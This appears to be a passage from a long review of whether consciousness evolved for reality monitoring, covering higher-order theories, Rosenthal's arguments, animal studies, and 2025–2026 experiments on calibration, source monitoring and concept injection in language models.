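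The result suggests that healthy rats learn not to treat food they expect as food they have tasted, and that early brain damage can disrupt this. But it doesn't establish that rats have a reality monitor, because with practice the tone may call up a less detailed representation of the food, one no longer vivid enough to be mistaken for the food itself. The rats with brain damage could then have abnormally strong expectations rather than faulty monitoring, just as a hallucination can arise from either a strong internal signal or a low threshold.

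If rats have a reality monitor, it works on taste, which detects only what is in the mouth. That is some evidence against a close link between reality monitoring and long-range vision, though a monitor that evolved for vision could have spread to other senses. Rats and people also descend from the same early land vertebrates, so rats cannot show whether the ability is older than life on land. Holland's procedure needs neither language nor long-range vision, and a version for fish would be a better test.

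## Could the monitoring be done without consciousness?

A rat might learn to treat a meal it expects differently from one it has tasted without consciously experiencing either. Planning, deciding when to stop looking, and every other function that theorists have given consciousness might also be possible without it. Rosenthal, a founder of the higher-order approach, argues in *Consciousness and its function* (2008) that thoughts, desires and intentions gain little or nothing from being conscious.

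Rosenthal asks what a conscious thought can do that the same thought could not do if it were unconscious. He does not dispute that an animal does better awake than asleep or anaesthetised.

### Thinking in the dark

On Rosenthal's account, a thought leads to other thoughts and to actions because of its content. Someone who believes it is raining and wants to stay dry takes an umbrella, and this is rational because the belief, the desire and the action fit together. Unconscious thoughts have contents too, so they should have much the same effects and be just as rational. People often find that the answer to a problem comes to them, presumably because they have been working on it unconsciously.

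Rosenthal's experimental evidence is weaker, so his case depends mostly on the argument from content. He relies on a 2006 study in which Ap Dijksterhuis and colleagues found that people made better complex choices when they had not deliberated consciously, but a much larger replication in 2015 found no such advantage. He also cites Benjamin Libet's finding that brain activity leading up to a voluntary movement begins before people are aware of deciding to move. Rosenthal takes this early activity to be the decision itself, which causes the movement first and becomes conscious afterwards. Critics dispute that the activity marks a decision at all.

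Rosenthal also has an answer to the experiment in which people often completed "ref..." with the forbidden word "referee" if they had seen it only unconsciously. He points out that, as far as they knew, they had seen no word, so "referee" did not seem to break the rule. This explanation works less well for the blindsight patient GY. He had to name the opposite of a pattern's real position, which he could have done by reversing his guess.

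Rosenthal deliberately leaves perception out of his argument, so it does not apply directly to PRM. But he comments on Lawrence Weiskrantz's proposal that people can think flexibly only about what they consciously perceive. He argues that thinking flexibly about a percept probably produces the thought that one is perceiving it, and that this thought makes the percept conscious. The benefit could then come entirely from the flexible thinking rather than from consciousness.

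### Monitoring the wrong thing

Rosenthal thinks people usually don't need to represent their plans or reasoning in order to correct them, although higher-order theory seems to suggest this as an obvious use for consciousness. A mistaken step in an argument tends to clash with the person's other beliefs, and the clash can lead them to correct it without any monitoring.

Rosenthal thinks that even when a brain monitors its own states, the monitoring may have the wrong content to make them conscious. A monitor could register that a certain belief conflicts with others without representing the person as having that belief. On his theory, only a thought along the lines of "I am in this state" could make the belief conscious, and the discriminator's signal in PRM does not represent the person. Rosenthal could therefore accept that the discriminator exists, is useful and evolved by natural selection,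 and still deny that it makes anything conscious.

He then needs another explanation of why so many human thoughts are conscious. He imagines creatures that can talk but whose thoughts are all unconscious. They start to explain what others say and do by supposing that inner thoughts and desires cause it. They then apply this theory to themselves, at first by observing their own behaviour. With practice the inference becomes automatic, until being disposed to say "it's raining" is enough to prompt the thought "I think it's raining", with no sense of having inferred it. The belief that it is raining is then conscious.

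Understanding minds in this way helps creatures live together, but Rosenthal thinks they would already have had that benefit when they were still inferring their own thoughts from their behaviour. He regards immediate awareness as a by-product whose effects are too small and varied for selection to have favoured it. He concedes that it might make people aware of their thoughts faster and more often. Selection often favours speed, so it isn't obvious why that wouldn't matter.

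Critics used to cite this conclusion as a reason to reject higher-order theory. They said that consciousness plainly has a function, so a theory that gives it little to do must be wrong. Rosenthal argues instead that if there are independent reasons to think consciousness does little, they support a theory that predicts this.

*The utility of conscious thinking on higher-order theory* (2012) accepts that awareness of a thought does not improve the thought or the inferences that follow from it, but holds that awareness lets people reason about their own thinking. Someone stuck on a hard problem can notice that they are getting nowhere and leave it until the next day. On this view, complex thinking is usually conscious because it is the kind most worth assessing. The paper also observes that people whose solutions "pop into" mind have normally done some conscious work on the problem first.

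Rosenthal could reply that a brain can register a lack of progress without representing anyone as thinking, just as it can register a conflict between beliefs. That seems right for simple cases, such as giving up on a search after a while. The reply is less plausible when someone decides to try again tomorrow because they always reason badly when tired, since that reason is a thought about themselves.

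### Identity, necessity and by-product

Three different claims about how awareness relates to monitoring are easy to confuse:

| Claim | What it means | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Awareness is the monitoring | Either one occurring without the other |
| Necessity | The monitoring cannot work without awareness | Monitoring without awareness |
| By-product | Awareness accompanies the monitoring but does not help it | A change in awareness alone that makes the monitoring better or worse |

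The claims also have different implications for evolution. Selection favoured hearts for pumping blood, and the thudding sound came with it. On the by-product claim, awareness is like the sound. If awareness is identical with the monitoring, any selection for the monitoring was also selection for awareness, and it makes no sense to ask what awareness adds. Someone who claims that awareness is necessary for the monitoring has to explain what it contributes that the monitor needs.

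PRM, as Michel presents it, comes closest to identifying consciousness with monitoring, because a percept is conscious if and only if the monitor sends the belief system a pointer to it. Experiments in which people judged their answers about digits they reported not seeing are evidence against the claim that metacognition in general requires consciousness. They are weaker evidence against PRM, because judging whether an answer was right is different from judging whether a signal comes from the world. A more direct test would look for a signal that a person's brain treats as real and that gives them a stubborn inclination to believe in what it represents, although they sincerely deny experiencing it.

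The by-product claim is the hardest to test, because if a single mechanism produces both awareness and good monitoring, experimenters may never be able to change one without changing the other. Timing could provide indirect evidence. If the monitor's output had always finished influencing belief before the person became aware of anything, awareness would come too late to help, as Rosenthal thinks it does with decisions. But researchers would first have to agree on when people become aware, and they have not done so for vision.

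Brown and colleagues suggest that metacognition might have evolved first, without any connection to consciousness, and that the same mechanism later came to support conscious experience. This would explain why magnetic stimulation of the prefrontal cortex affects both. It would also mean that some animals monitor their own states without being conscious of them, so evidence of metacognition in an animal would not be enough to show that it has experiences.

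### A program that knows when to stop

Michael Herzog and Adrien Doerig helped run the experiments with Vernier stimuli on which Fleming and Michel base much of their case that conscious vision is slow. But in *Silver bullets and sensory horizons*, Herzog and Doerig reject Fleming and Michel's conclusion. They object that a system could plan, monitor reality and decide when to stop gathering evidence without being conscious, so consciousness might have no effects at all. They also think that this theory, like its current rivals, relies on a few factors to explain too much.

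A very simple program, which hardly anyone would think had experiences, can do part of this monitoring. Suppose a camera scans a plain, and each glance gives evidence that averages 0 if there is no predator and 1 if there is one, with a standard deviation of 1. The program starts at even odds. A glance with evidence x multiplies the odds in favour of a predator by e^(x − 0.5), and the program stops once the probability of a predator exceeds 90%. If three glances in a row give evidence of 1.5, the odds rise to 2.7, 7.4 and then 20 to 1, and the program stops after the third, when the probability is 95%. The program could also label any simulated images as it created them, so that they never affected the odds.

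Functionalists hold that a mental state is defined by what it does, so they can reply that Herzog and Doerig assume what is in dispute. Someone who says that a system performs these functions without consciousness must already believe that consciousness is something more than the functions. Likewise, someone who says that the molecules of a gas could move just as fast without the gas being hot has already assumed that heat is something other than their motion.

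Functionalists still lack the kind of explanation that physicists have for heat. Physicists can explain why fast-moving molecules burn skin and push up the mercury in a thermometer, and after that nothing about heat remains to be explained. Nobody has a comparable explanation of why marking a signal as real should feel like anything. Another commentator finds Fleming and Michel's account of function plausible, but notes that there are many ways to mark information as special and that the account does not say why this one should involve experience. This objection doesn't refute the claim that awareness is the monitoring, but it shows how much depends on that claim. Predators, distance and planning may explain why monitoring evolved, but they explain why awareness evolved only if awareness is the monitoring or the monitoring needs it.

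Functionalists also don't have to accept that the predator program is conscious, because PRM requires much more. Michel describes a robot with colour sensors, a discriminator and a general system for forming beliefs. When its discriminator mistakes noise for red, the robot reports that it knows there is nothing red in front of it but still has an urge to believe there is. If its red and blue sensors give nearly the same signals, it says that the two colours look the same to it, even though it knows they differ. Michel suggests that such a robot is as good a guess as any at what a conscious machine would be like. Lau, who proposed a similar robot, accepts that people's intuitions about it vary, but asks whether anyone has a more plausible alternative.

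Most theories of consciousness face the problem of how much a system needs in order to be conscious. Doerig, Schurger and Herzog (2020), in *Hard Criteria for Empirical Theories of Consciousness*, ask whether a tiny network that met a theory's conditions would be conscious, and which systems other than brains would be. They doubt that higher-order theories can answer both questions. Loose conditions may let a handful of artificial neurons qualify, and theorists who tighten them need a reason beyond wanting to exclude such networks. Defenders of PRM think it can meet the challenge. They could say, for example, that a tiny network has no beliefs for the discriminator to influence, so it does not perform the function.

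### Awareness of a state that isn't there

If awareness is a kind of monitoring, it matters what happens when the monitoring is wrong. A higher-order state can make a mild mistake, getting some detail of a first-order state wrong, or a radical one, representing a first-order state that does not exist. According to *Is Higher-Order Misrepresentation Empirically Plausible?*, higher-order theorists disagree about whether a higher-order state is enough to produce an experience even when the state it represents does not exist.

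*Higher-order theories of consciousness and what-it-is-like-ness* (Farrell, 2017) examines an argument that radically mistaken higher-order thoughts lead to a contradiction. Suppose a woman is not seeing red but has a higher-order thought that she is. On higher-order theories, there is then something it is like for her to be in the state of seeing red. But there can be something it is like for her to be in a state only if she is in it, so she both is and isn't seeing red.

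Higher-order theorists can avoid this problem by denying that she has to be in the state. *A heterodox defense of the actualist higher-order thought theory* explains that the content of her thought is "I, myself, am seeing red", and that having this thought makes it seem to her that she is seeing red. On Rosenthal's view, that appearance is all that consciousness requires. Farrell replies that theorists who make this move must also show that people are aware of all their conscious states. Both arguments depend on what "something it is like" means, and Farrell concludes that higher-order theories fail if they aim to explain experience in this sense.

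Sam Coleman proposed a different solution, in which the higher-order state quotes the first-order state instead of describing it. A quotation contains the words it quotes, so it can't misdescribe them. In *Misrepresentation and mental appearance* (2018), Rosenthal rejects both the original objection and mental quotation as an answer to it.

The pointer in PRM has some of the same advantages as quotation. A program that follows an outdated pointer finds whatever is now stored at that address. If the discriminator pointed to idle neurons, the belief system would presumably find only their background activity, and the person would experience something faint or nothing at all, not a vivid red dot. On this reading, the monitor can make the wrong signal conscious but can't produce an experience from nothing.

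Whether awareness is useful also depends on how often these mistakes happen. The 2012 paper assumes that people rarely have higher-order thoughts about states they are not in, so such thoughts would seldom mislead people reasoning about their own thinking. Rosenthal is more pessimistic. He cites studies by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in which people sincerely gave false accounts of why they had made a choice, apparently because they wanted their behaviour to make sense. If such errors are common, people's awareness of their reasons is a poor basis for correcting their reasoning. Awareness of perception would not be equally unreliable, because the experiments with imagined stripes suggest that people confuse imagination with perception only slightly, and mostly when the real signal is faint.

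### Infants and animals

Higher-order theorists have several answers to the objection that their theory demands too much of infants and animals, besides the appeal to simple comparative concepts. Brown and colleagues report that some theorists think the necessary concepts are innate, while others think higher-order states don't need concepts. PRM is a theory of the second kind, because its higher-order states are only indexes. Metacognition also need not involve deliberate reflection, since it includes recognising without effort that one is imagining something or has just made a mistake.

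Brown and his co-authors also think that animals may differ in the kind of consciousness they have. They use the psychologist Endel Tulving's distinction between awareness of oneself as the subject of an experience, which perhaps only humans have, and awareness of things and facts, which other primates may share. Other animals may have only more basic forms of awareness, such as awareness of their bodily state, which involve no higher-order representation. But if an animal has such awareness, and it is an experience, then higher-order theory does not explain all experience.

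Rosenthal's answer depends on the kind of state. He thinks a creature needs language, or something close to it, to be conscious of its thoughts and desires, and he sees little reason to suppose that other animals are. He does think that their perceptions are often conscious, and his explanation of how this came about begins with perceptual error. An animal might freeze at a stick it has mistaken for a snake, then discover its mistake. Some notion of a thing looking like a snake would help it make sense of what happened. Theories of reality monitoring start from the same kind of mistake, though Rosenthal again denies that conscious perception spread because it was useful.

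Peter Carruthers objects that having so many higher-order thoughts would use a great deal of the brain, so they would not have evolved without a large benefit. Rosenthal replies that nobody has shown how much of the brain they would use, and that traits sometimes spread without being useful, or even when they somewhat harm the animal. A monitor that only sends pointers would use less of the brain, and a baby or a mouse could easily have one. But as theorists make the monitor simpler, it becomes harder to explain why a small program that did the same thing would not be conscious.

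### Caring about what one senses

On a rival account, consciousness evolved to make things matter to animals. In 2022 Axel Cleeremans and Catherine Tallon-Baudry proposed that experience has value in itself, an idea that *The value of consciousness* develops. Evolution has shaped how all organisms behave, but some also act for reasons of their own, even when this threatens their survival, as when people go on hunger strike or climb dangerous mountains. According to this account, experience lets an animal act on what it prefers, not only on what helps it survive and reproduce.

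Walter Veit argues that consciousness began even earlier, with feelings in the Cambrian period, which ended more than 80 million years before vertebrates moved onto land. A thirsty animal near a predator has to weigh water against danger, which is easier if it can rate both on a single scale of good and bad. Veit thinks feelings provided this scale. If he is right, fish could have pleasant and unpleasant experiences even if they have no visual experience.

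But Herzog and Doerig's objection to reality monitoring applies here too. Pober argues in *Non-Experiential Evaluation* that the need for a common scale would probably not have led to feelings, because unconscious emotional processes and the brain's reward-learning system can also provide one. For instance, the model that best fitted the choices of Armin Lak's mice used only confidence and learned value, not how the mice felt. A preference that works against survival doesn't require experience either, since a reward system can drive an animal towards something harmful whether or not the animal enjoys it.

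Defenders of the value account can reply, as functionalists do, that valuing something in the right way is having a feeling about it. The difficulty of getting from a function to an experience therefore doesn't favour either account, but experiments on people might help decide between them. If reality monitoring makes states conscious, damage to the monitor should affect which pains and pleasures people feel. Such damage might instead affect what people see but leave their feelings intact if feelings came first and depend on another mechanism.

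### Theories that suit people

Experiments on people can test such predictions only because people can say what they experience. Nobody has an equivalent test for a fish. Mazor thinks this lack of evidence and the moral importance of consciousness together distort which theories succeed. People tend to care about other creatures to the extent they think those creatures have experiences. They also want to believe that they treat others well, so they have a motive to deny that the creatures they harm have experiences. In one study, people thought sheep and cows had less of a mind if they expected to eat meat later than if they expected to eat fruit.

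People can't choose to believe whatever suits them, so they look for respectable reasons to believe it. Following the philosopher Daniel Williams, Mazor calls the result a marketplace of rationalizations, in which those who supply such reasons receive publications, grants and citations. People would also like to hear that they will live for a long time. Mortality data limit what scientists can promise them, but no comparable data limit theories of consciousness in other species.

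Mazor's examples go back to Descartes, who defended his view that animals are unconscious machines as "not so much cruel to beasts but respectful to human beings", since it implied that people commit no crime in killing and eating them. Mazor notes that theories restricting consciousness to living things have become more popular just as people have begun to worry about the moral consequences of conscious AI. He does not accuse individual scientists of bad faith, and he accepts that there may be good reasons for any of these theories.

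Motives can also work in the other direction, since people who love animals may welcome a theory on which animals have rich experiences. Motives can especially influence the choice between identity and by-product, because two people could agree on everything a trout's brain does and still disagree about whether the trout experiences anything. One might think its monitoring is awareness, while the other thinks awareness is something extra that only some monitors have.

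## Do trained networks monitor the reliability of their own states?

Trained networks are easier to study than animals because researchers can read every number a network computes, change any of them and run the same input again. They can learn a good deal about whether a network monitors its own states without deciding whether it experiences them.

In 2023 Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues compiled a list of properties that, according to the main scientific theories of consciousness, a conscious system should have. They published an updated version in 2025. Four of these "indicators" come from higher-order theories:

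- HOT-1: perception that is generative, top-down or noisy, so that some activity in the perceptual system does not come from the world.
- HOT-2: metacognitive monitoring that distinguishes reliable perceptual representations from noise.
- HOT-3: a general system for forming beliefs and choosing actions, with a strong disposition to update beliefs according to the results of the monitoring.
- HOT-4: sparse and smooth coding that produces a "quality space", like the map of similarities that Lau and Michel use to explain why red looks the way it does.

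HOT-2 concerns telling reliable percepts from noise, and it closely matches the monitor in PRM. But most recent experiments use language models, networks that learn to predict the next word of a text. These models received only text, so they had no sights or sounds to check. Researchers instead tested related abilities, such as judging whether an answer is right, telling the model's own words from a user's, and detecting interference with the model's internal states.

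### Networks that bet

Antoine Pasquali, Bert Timmermans and Axel Cleeremans built some of the first self-monitoring networks of this kind in 2010. In their simulation of blindsight, one network learned to locate a stimulus. A second network received only a comparison between the first network's input and output, and learned to bet high when the first network was right and low when it was wrong. When the researchers degraded the stimuli, the first network still located many of them, but the second network's bets became a poor guide to the first network's accuracy, much like GY's bets about his blind field. The simulation shows that one network can learn to monitor another, but not whether a network would develop a monitor without a designer providing one.

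Language models offered a way to study that question because nobody had designed them to monitor themselves. When a model answers a multiple-choice question, it assigns a probability to each option, and researchers can treat the probability of the chosen option as the model's confidence. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), Saurav Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that larger models were reasonably well calibrated when the questions had the right format. With further training, the models could also predict whether they knew the answer to a question. Another team trained GPT-3 to express its uncertainty in words, and it remained moderately well calibrated on unfamiliar kinds of question.

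A model that reports on its own knowledge may not be inspecting that knowledge. Lindsey describes a case in which researchers traced the circuit a model used to distinguish names it knew from names it didn't. This circuit seemed to work separately from the circuits that retrieved facts about the person. A model could therefore answer "do you know who this is?" from a cue such as familiarity, as people sometimes do.

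### Calibration in 2025 and 2026

Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognition in LLMs*, review research up to mid-2026 and find that models' metacognitive sensitivity is generally weak to moderate. Smaller models are overconfident on most tasks, and larger ones mainly on hard tasks. In one comparison, people adjusted their confidence after seeing how well they had done, but models struggled to do so. Some commercial models were better than people at distinguishing their correct predictions of American football results from their wrong ones, but experiments of this kind often used fewer than 50 examples.

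The results also depend on how researchers measure confidence. In one study, leading models, including GPT-5.2 from December 2025, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and more than 75% of the ratings fell on three values. A scale from 0 to 20 gave more informative ratings. In that study, metacognitive efficiency (the ratio of meta-d' to d') was between about 0.62 and 0.92 for stated confidence. Another study calculated confidence from the probabilities that models assigned to their answers and found ratios of about 0.85 to 1.05. Networks might therefore contain better information about their accuracy than they report, but the second study tested only small models on short questions, so the difference could come from the models or the questions.

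Models can reason better without monitoring themselves better. In one study of digit puzzles, models that worked through long chains of steps gave better answers but were worse at judging which answers were right. Liu and colleagues report that models can predict better than chance whether they will succeed at a task, but often don't change their approach when they predict failure. HOT-3 requires monitoring to change what a system believes, so a correct prediction with no further effect does not meet it.

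### The user's words or the model's own

In Johnson's experiments, people had to judge whether they had heard a word or only imagined it. Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, gave a similar task to four versions of Google's Gemma 3 (March 2025) and to Meta's Llama 3.3 (December 2024) and Llama 4 (April 2025). On some trials, the model received a pair of words and had to repeat the second. On others, it received only the first word and had to supply a second. It then had to state whether the second word had come from outside or from itself, and rate its confidence from 1 to 6.

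When the question came within the same trial, all six models were right about their own words 100% of the time. Ranjan and colleagues attribute this to the word still being in the text the model was processing. If the prompt contains one word and the reply contains two, the model can identify the second word as its own by comparing them, without any record of having produced it.

Accuracy for the user's words varied more, often because the models failed to copy them. In one version of the test, the smallest Gemma model failed to copy 63% of the words correctly. When a model replaces the user's word with its own, the question of where the word came from has no correct answer, because it could refer to either word.

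In a second experiment, the models went through a whole block of word pairs before answering any questions about sources. Without feedback, they correctly identified the source of about 76% of the user's words but attributed about 62% of their own words to the user. People make the same kind of mistake when they take imagined words for heard ones, but the models were also poor at telling the two sources apart. If the two kinds of word were equally common, the models' overall accuracy was 57%, where guessing would give 50%.

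Feedback after each answer brought accuracy to about 57% for both kinds of word, so overall accuracy hardly changed. On average, feedback made the models less inclined to answer "the user" but no better at telling the two kinds apart. The models differed widely, however. Without feedback, Llama 3.3 had a d' of about 2 in the shorter version of the test, while most of the others were near zero. With feedback, the smallest Gemma model had a d' of about −1, so it systematically gave the wrong answer.

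Confidence did not predict accuracy after the delay. Confidence in right and wrong answers differed by an average of 0.001 points on the six-point scale. Llama 3.3 was the best at telling the sources apart, and its d' rose to 2.3 in the shorter test with feedback. Yet the probability that it gave higher confidence to a right answer than to a wrong one was only 34%, where 50% would mean that confidence was uninformative.

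Some of the failures may have occurred because the researchers left the maximum length of text each model could process at the software's default setting. If a conversation exceeded that limit, its earliest words would have dropped out of the input, and the model could only have guessed where they came from. The models tested are also now well behind the strongest available, but the contrast between an immediate and a delayed test is useful with any model.

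### Predicting the strength of a belief

Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) studied HOT-3 in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*. They tested Llama 3.3 and the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 with prompts that contradicted what the models had learned in training, for example by claiming that the capital of France is New York. As a model worked towards an answer, they copied its internal states into a separate run of the same model, which was prompted to describe what the copied state represented. The more often this produced "Paris", the stronger they judged the model's belief in Paris to be. They subtracted the score for the false answer from the score for the true one, so a positive result meant that the belief in the true answer was stronger.

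For Gemma, the median difference was 0.45 when the prompt contained only the question and −0.35 when it also asserted the false answer. It was −0.40 when the prompt attributed the falsehood to an encyclopedia and −0.22 when the prompt attributed it to an anonymous Reddit post. Llama favored the true answer more strongly, with a difference of 0.61 for the question alone and 0.21 after the assertion.

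The researchers then strengthened the representation of whichever answer the model had not chosen. This raised that answer's probability relative to the other in 67% to 85% of cases, depending on the model, the task and the answer. They counted any such increase as a success, even if the model's final answer stayed the same. The experiment therefore shows that these representations influence answers, but not that they usually determine them.

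To test self-monitoring, the researchers sorted the belief scores into low, medium and high, showed each model 30 questions labelled with its own scores, and asked it to predict the labels for new questions. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time. On factual questions, accuracy was between 42% and 54%. On a harder task about what a pronoun refers to, Gemma was right 39% to 43% of the time and Llama about 35%.

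Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, suspected that the models could be doing this without consulting their own states. They trained a simple classifier using only the representations of two names from each question, such as "France" and "Rome", taken before the model had processed them.

| Model and score predicted | Model's accuracy | Classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
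| Llama, strength of true answer | 46% | 50% |
| Llama, strength of false answer | 54% | 55% |
| Gemma, strength of true answer | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma, strength of false answer | 42% | 50% |

The classifier learned from up to 450 examples and the models from only 30, so the table does not compare their ability fairly. But it does show that the names alone contain enough information to produce scores like the models'. Singh and colleagues suggest that how common a name is may be part of the explanation.

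Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues also argued for self-monitoring from an experiment in which they inserted a representation of the false answer into Gemma's states and left the text unchanged. The proportion of "high" predictions for that answer rose from 17% to 47%. Singh and colleagues reply that the insertion would also disturb an ordinary calculation about the names. Even if the models were monitoring their beliefs, nobody has shown that the monitoring changes those beliefs, which is the part of HOT-3 that matters most to PRM. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues accept that it is still unclear how models would use monitoring to update beliefs.

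Singh and colleagues adapted their method from a 2025 study by Li Ji-An and colleagues, in which models learned to predict measurements of their own activity. They repeated part of that study with two Llama 3.1 models, from July 2024. When they shuffled the labels used to define the measurement, so that the measurement no longer reflected anything meaningful in the text, accuracy fell nearly to the level of always choosing the more common answer. Ordinary learning about the text could therefore explain the original success. The result does not rule out self-monitoring, since a model might have access to some aspects of its activity but not to an arbitrary one the experimenters chose.

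### Planted concepts

Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tried to avoid this problem by changing a model's internal states directly. Language models process text in layers, and the numbers each layer produces are called activations. Lindsey recorded the activations for a prompt such as "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activations for similar prompts about other words. The difference represents bread, and adding it to the activations during another task pushes the model towards that concept.

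The prompt explained that a researcher might inject a "thought" and asked whether the model detected one. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept, then named the concept. Claude Opus 4.1, the newest of nine Claude models dating from early 2024 to August 2025, succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. None of the nine reported an injection in 100 trials without one. Injections also did not make Opus 4.1 answer yes to unrelated questions, so a general tendency to say yes cannot explain the result.

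Detection depended heavily on the prompt. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without mentioning injections, yes answers rose from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of 50 answers seemed to reflect the injected concept.

Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to reality monitoring. Lindsey injected an unrelated concept while a model read a sentence, then asked the model either to name the word it was thinking about or to copy the sentence. All nine models did well above chance at both tasks, so the injected concept did not replace the text. Lindsey finds this unsurprising because later layers represent more abstract information than the words themselves. A model could copy the sentence from earlier layers and name the concept from later ones without judging where either representation came from.

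A third experiment did require a judgement about source. Lindsey put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually answered that the word was an accident. If Lindsey had injected the concept of bread into the activations before that point, Opus 4.1 was more likely to accept the word as intended, and it sometimes invented a reason. Injecting the concept afterwards did not have this effect. The model's answer therefore depended partly on a record of its earlier activity, a kind of cue that could help a brain recognise its own imagery. The experiment also shows that a false record can mislead such a judgement.

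### Detecting a change without identifying it

Other teams have repeated the injection experiment with models whose activations anyone can inspect. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) tested 821 concepts on Llama 3.1 (405 billion parameters) and Qwen3 (235 billion). Among coherent answers, Qwen reported an injection on up to 54% of trials, depending on the layer, and Llama on up to 32%. Neither model reported one in its trials without an injection, which numbered 30 for one model and 50 for the other. But the models named the right concept on at most 14% of trials. When Qwen named a wrong concept, it was "apple" 75% of the time. If detection had depended on what the concept was, the wrong guesses should have resembled the right answers. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then guess what it is.

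They also found that Qwen tended to say yes to any question about strange mental events. At many layers, it was as likely to report that another model had received an injection as that it had received one itself. Even at a layer where the two rates differed, on 29% of trials an injection led it to report feeling as though it had hands. It also answered yes on 16% of trials when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At that layer it reported its own injections more often than any of these, which is some evidence of real detection, but much less than the headline rates suggest.

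*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces how Gemma 3 detects injected concepts. Different concepts activate different units in the layers soon after the injection, and these units suppress a common set of later units that otherwise push the model towards answering "no". Naming the concept depends on largely separate processes in later layers. This division resembles the one in HOSS between deciding that something is present and identifying it.

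Models seem to gain the ability to tell whether an injection has occurred at a particular stage of training. Before Gemma was trained to act as an assistant, it reported injections on about 40% of trials whether or not there had been one. Among successive versions of OLMo 3.1, a model from late 2025, the ability first appeared when the developers trained it on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, after training it to imitate good answers had not been enough. Lindsey also found that Claude models without this later training lacked the ability.

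Training also seems to make models reluctant to report an injection. When the researchers edited Gemma's activations to remove the component associated with refusing requests, its detection rate for weak injections rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and its false-alarm rate rose from 0% to 7.3%. A lower criterion could produce this change without any improvement in sensitivity. For an observer with a d' of 1.8, lowering the criterion enough to raise false alarms from 0.1% to 7.3% would raise hits from about 10% to about 64%, and a false-alarm rate of 0.1% could easily show up as zero in an experiment. On this reading, Gemma could already detect the injections but had a high criterion for reporting them. Phillips thinks the same is true of GY.

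In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model from late 2024 was also very unlikely to report an injected concept. They injected the concept while the model processed an opening exchange and removed it before asking any questions, so the model had to rely on what remained from the earlier text. The probability of "yes" was 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one. Activity in the model's intermediate layers differed much more clearly between the two cases, but this difference faded in the last few layers. When the prompt included a document explaining how a model might detect an injection, the probability of "yes" rose to 39.9% after an injection and 0.8% without one.

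The same document had the opposite effect on Llama 3.3, lowering its accuracy from 75% to 38%, which is worse than guessing. With a vaguer question, meaningless filler text helped the Qwen model more than the explanation did, raising its accuracy to 84%. These results make it hard to treat any single detection rate as a measure of what a model can do.

Singh and colleagues question whether the models detect injections specifically or react to anything unusual. They added trials that left the activations unchanged but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a certain concept. Of the five models they tested, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B reproduced Lindsey's result most clearly, but both also often classified these trials as injections. When the researchers allowed a third answer, that the text had been manipulated, Llama still tended to choose injection, and Qwen3 tended to answer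 that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B largely reproduced the original result but also failed this test, while Qwen2.5 72B almost never reported an injection.

Singh and colleagues point out that a rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever activity exceeded a certain level could pass the original test without representing its own states. They also think developers could probably train models to distinguish the two kinds of interference. The models' failure to distinguish them matters more for reality monitoring, which depends on that distinction, than for self-representation in general. None of these teams tested the strongest models of late 2026.

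### Taking the monitor out

If monitoring is useful, an agent should do worse without it. In *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?*, Phua (2025) trained small agents to move around a grid, classify a faint cue and bet on whether they were right. The agents had a shared workspace that held information about the cue, and a separate "self-model" that received a summary of the workspace and other internal activity. Phua trained 20 copies and tested each with and without the self-model.

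| | With self-model | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Correct classifications | 88.5% | 88.2% |
| Probability that a right answer gets more confidence than a wrong one | 92% | 50% |

Phua compares the result to blindsight, because the agent still performs well but its confidence is no longer informative. The design largely guarantees this result, because the part of the network that produced confidence received input only from the self-model, while the part that chose actions bypassed it. Without the self-model, the confidence rating stayed at about 0.54.

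Two other findings are more informative because the design did not guarantee them. When Phua disabled the workspace and kept the self-model, confidence also became uninformative. The self-model might instead have kept producing confident ratings that looked meaningful. In another experiment, agents with a self-model tolerated much more noise in the workspace than agents without one. They still tolerated the noise when Phua turned the self-model off and let the workspace guide actions directly, so something else in their design or training must have contributed to their tolerance.

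Xie (2026), in *Self-Monitoring Benefits from Structural Integration*, tested whether self-monitoring helps agents survive. The agents searched for food while predators chased them, and Xie scored them by how much they ate for each time they were caught. Some agents had extra parts that estimated confidence and surprise, predicted the agent's own future states and tracked a learned sense of time. In the harder settings, where self-monitoring should be useful, predators changed their behaviour, some food was poisonous and observations were noisy.

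Across 20 training runs, the added self-monitoring parts did not significantly improve performance. The confidence estimates hardly varied, and changing them had almost no effect on what the agents did. Xie then built the parts into the decision process, so that low confidence made an agent explore more and its predictions about itself fed directly into its choice of action. In the harder setting, these agents did 0.62 standard deviations better than the agents that had ignored these parts, though this fell just short of significance (p = 0.06). They did only 0.15 standard deviations better than agents with no self-monitoring (p = 0.67). An agent with a similar number of parameters but no monitoring did about as well.

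Twenty runs could miss a small benefit, but the result counts against the idea that adding a monitor generally helps an agent in danger. It is weaker evidence against Fleming and Michel's more specific proposal about planning. Xie's agents learned by trial and error and did not choose actions by simulating their outcomes, so they could not have confused a simulated predator with a real one. A test of that proposal would use agents that plan and perceive with the same network, and compare their performance with and without a component that distinguishes simulation from perception.

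## Do trained networks perform the same function, or only something like it?

Networks can estimate whether their answers are right, sometimes tell their own words from a user's, and sometimes notice concepts that experimenters plant in them. All three abilities resemble reality monitoring. Whether any of them is the same thing depends on what a reality monitor has to do, and the theories suggest four conditions:

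- Mixed sources: the same kind of internal activity can come from the world or from the system itself.
- Separate monitor: a mechanism other than the one that produces the activity judges where it came from.
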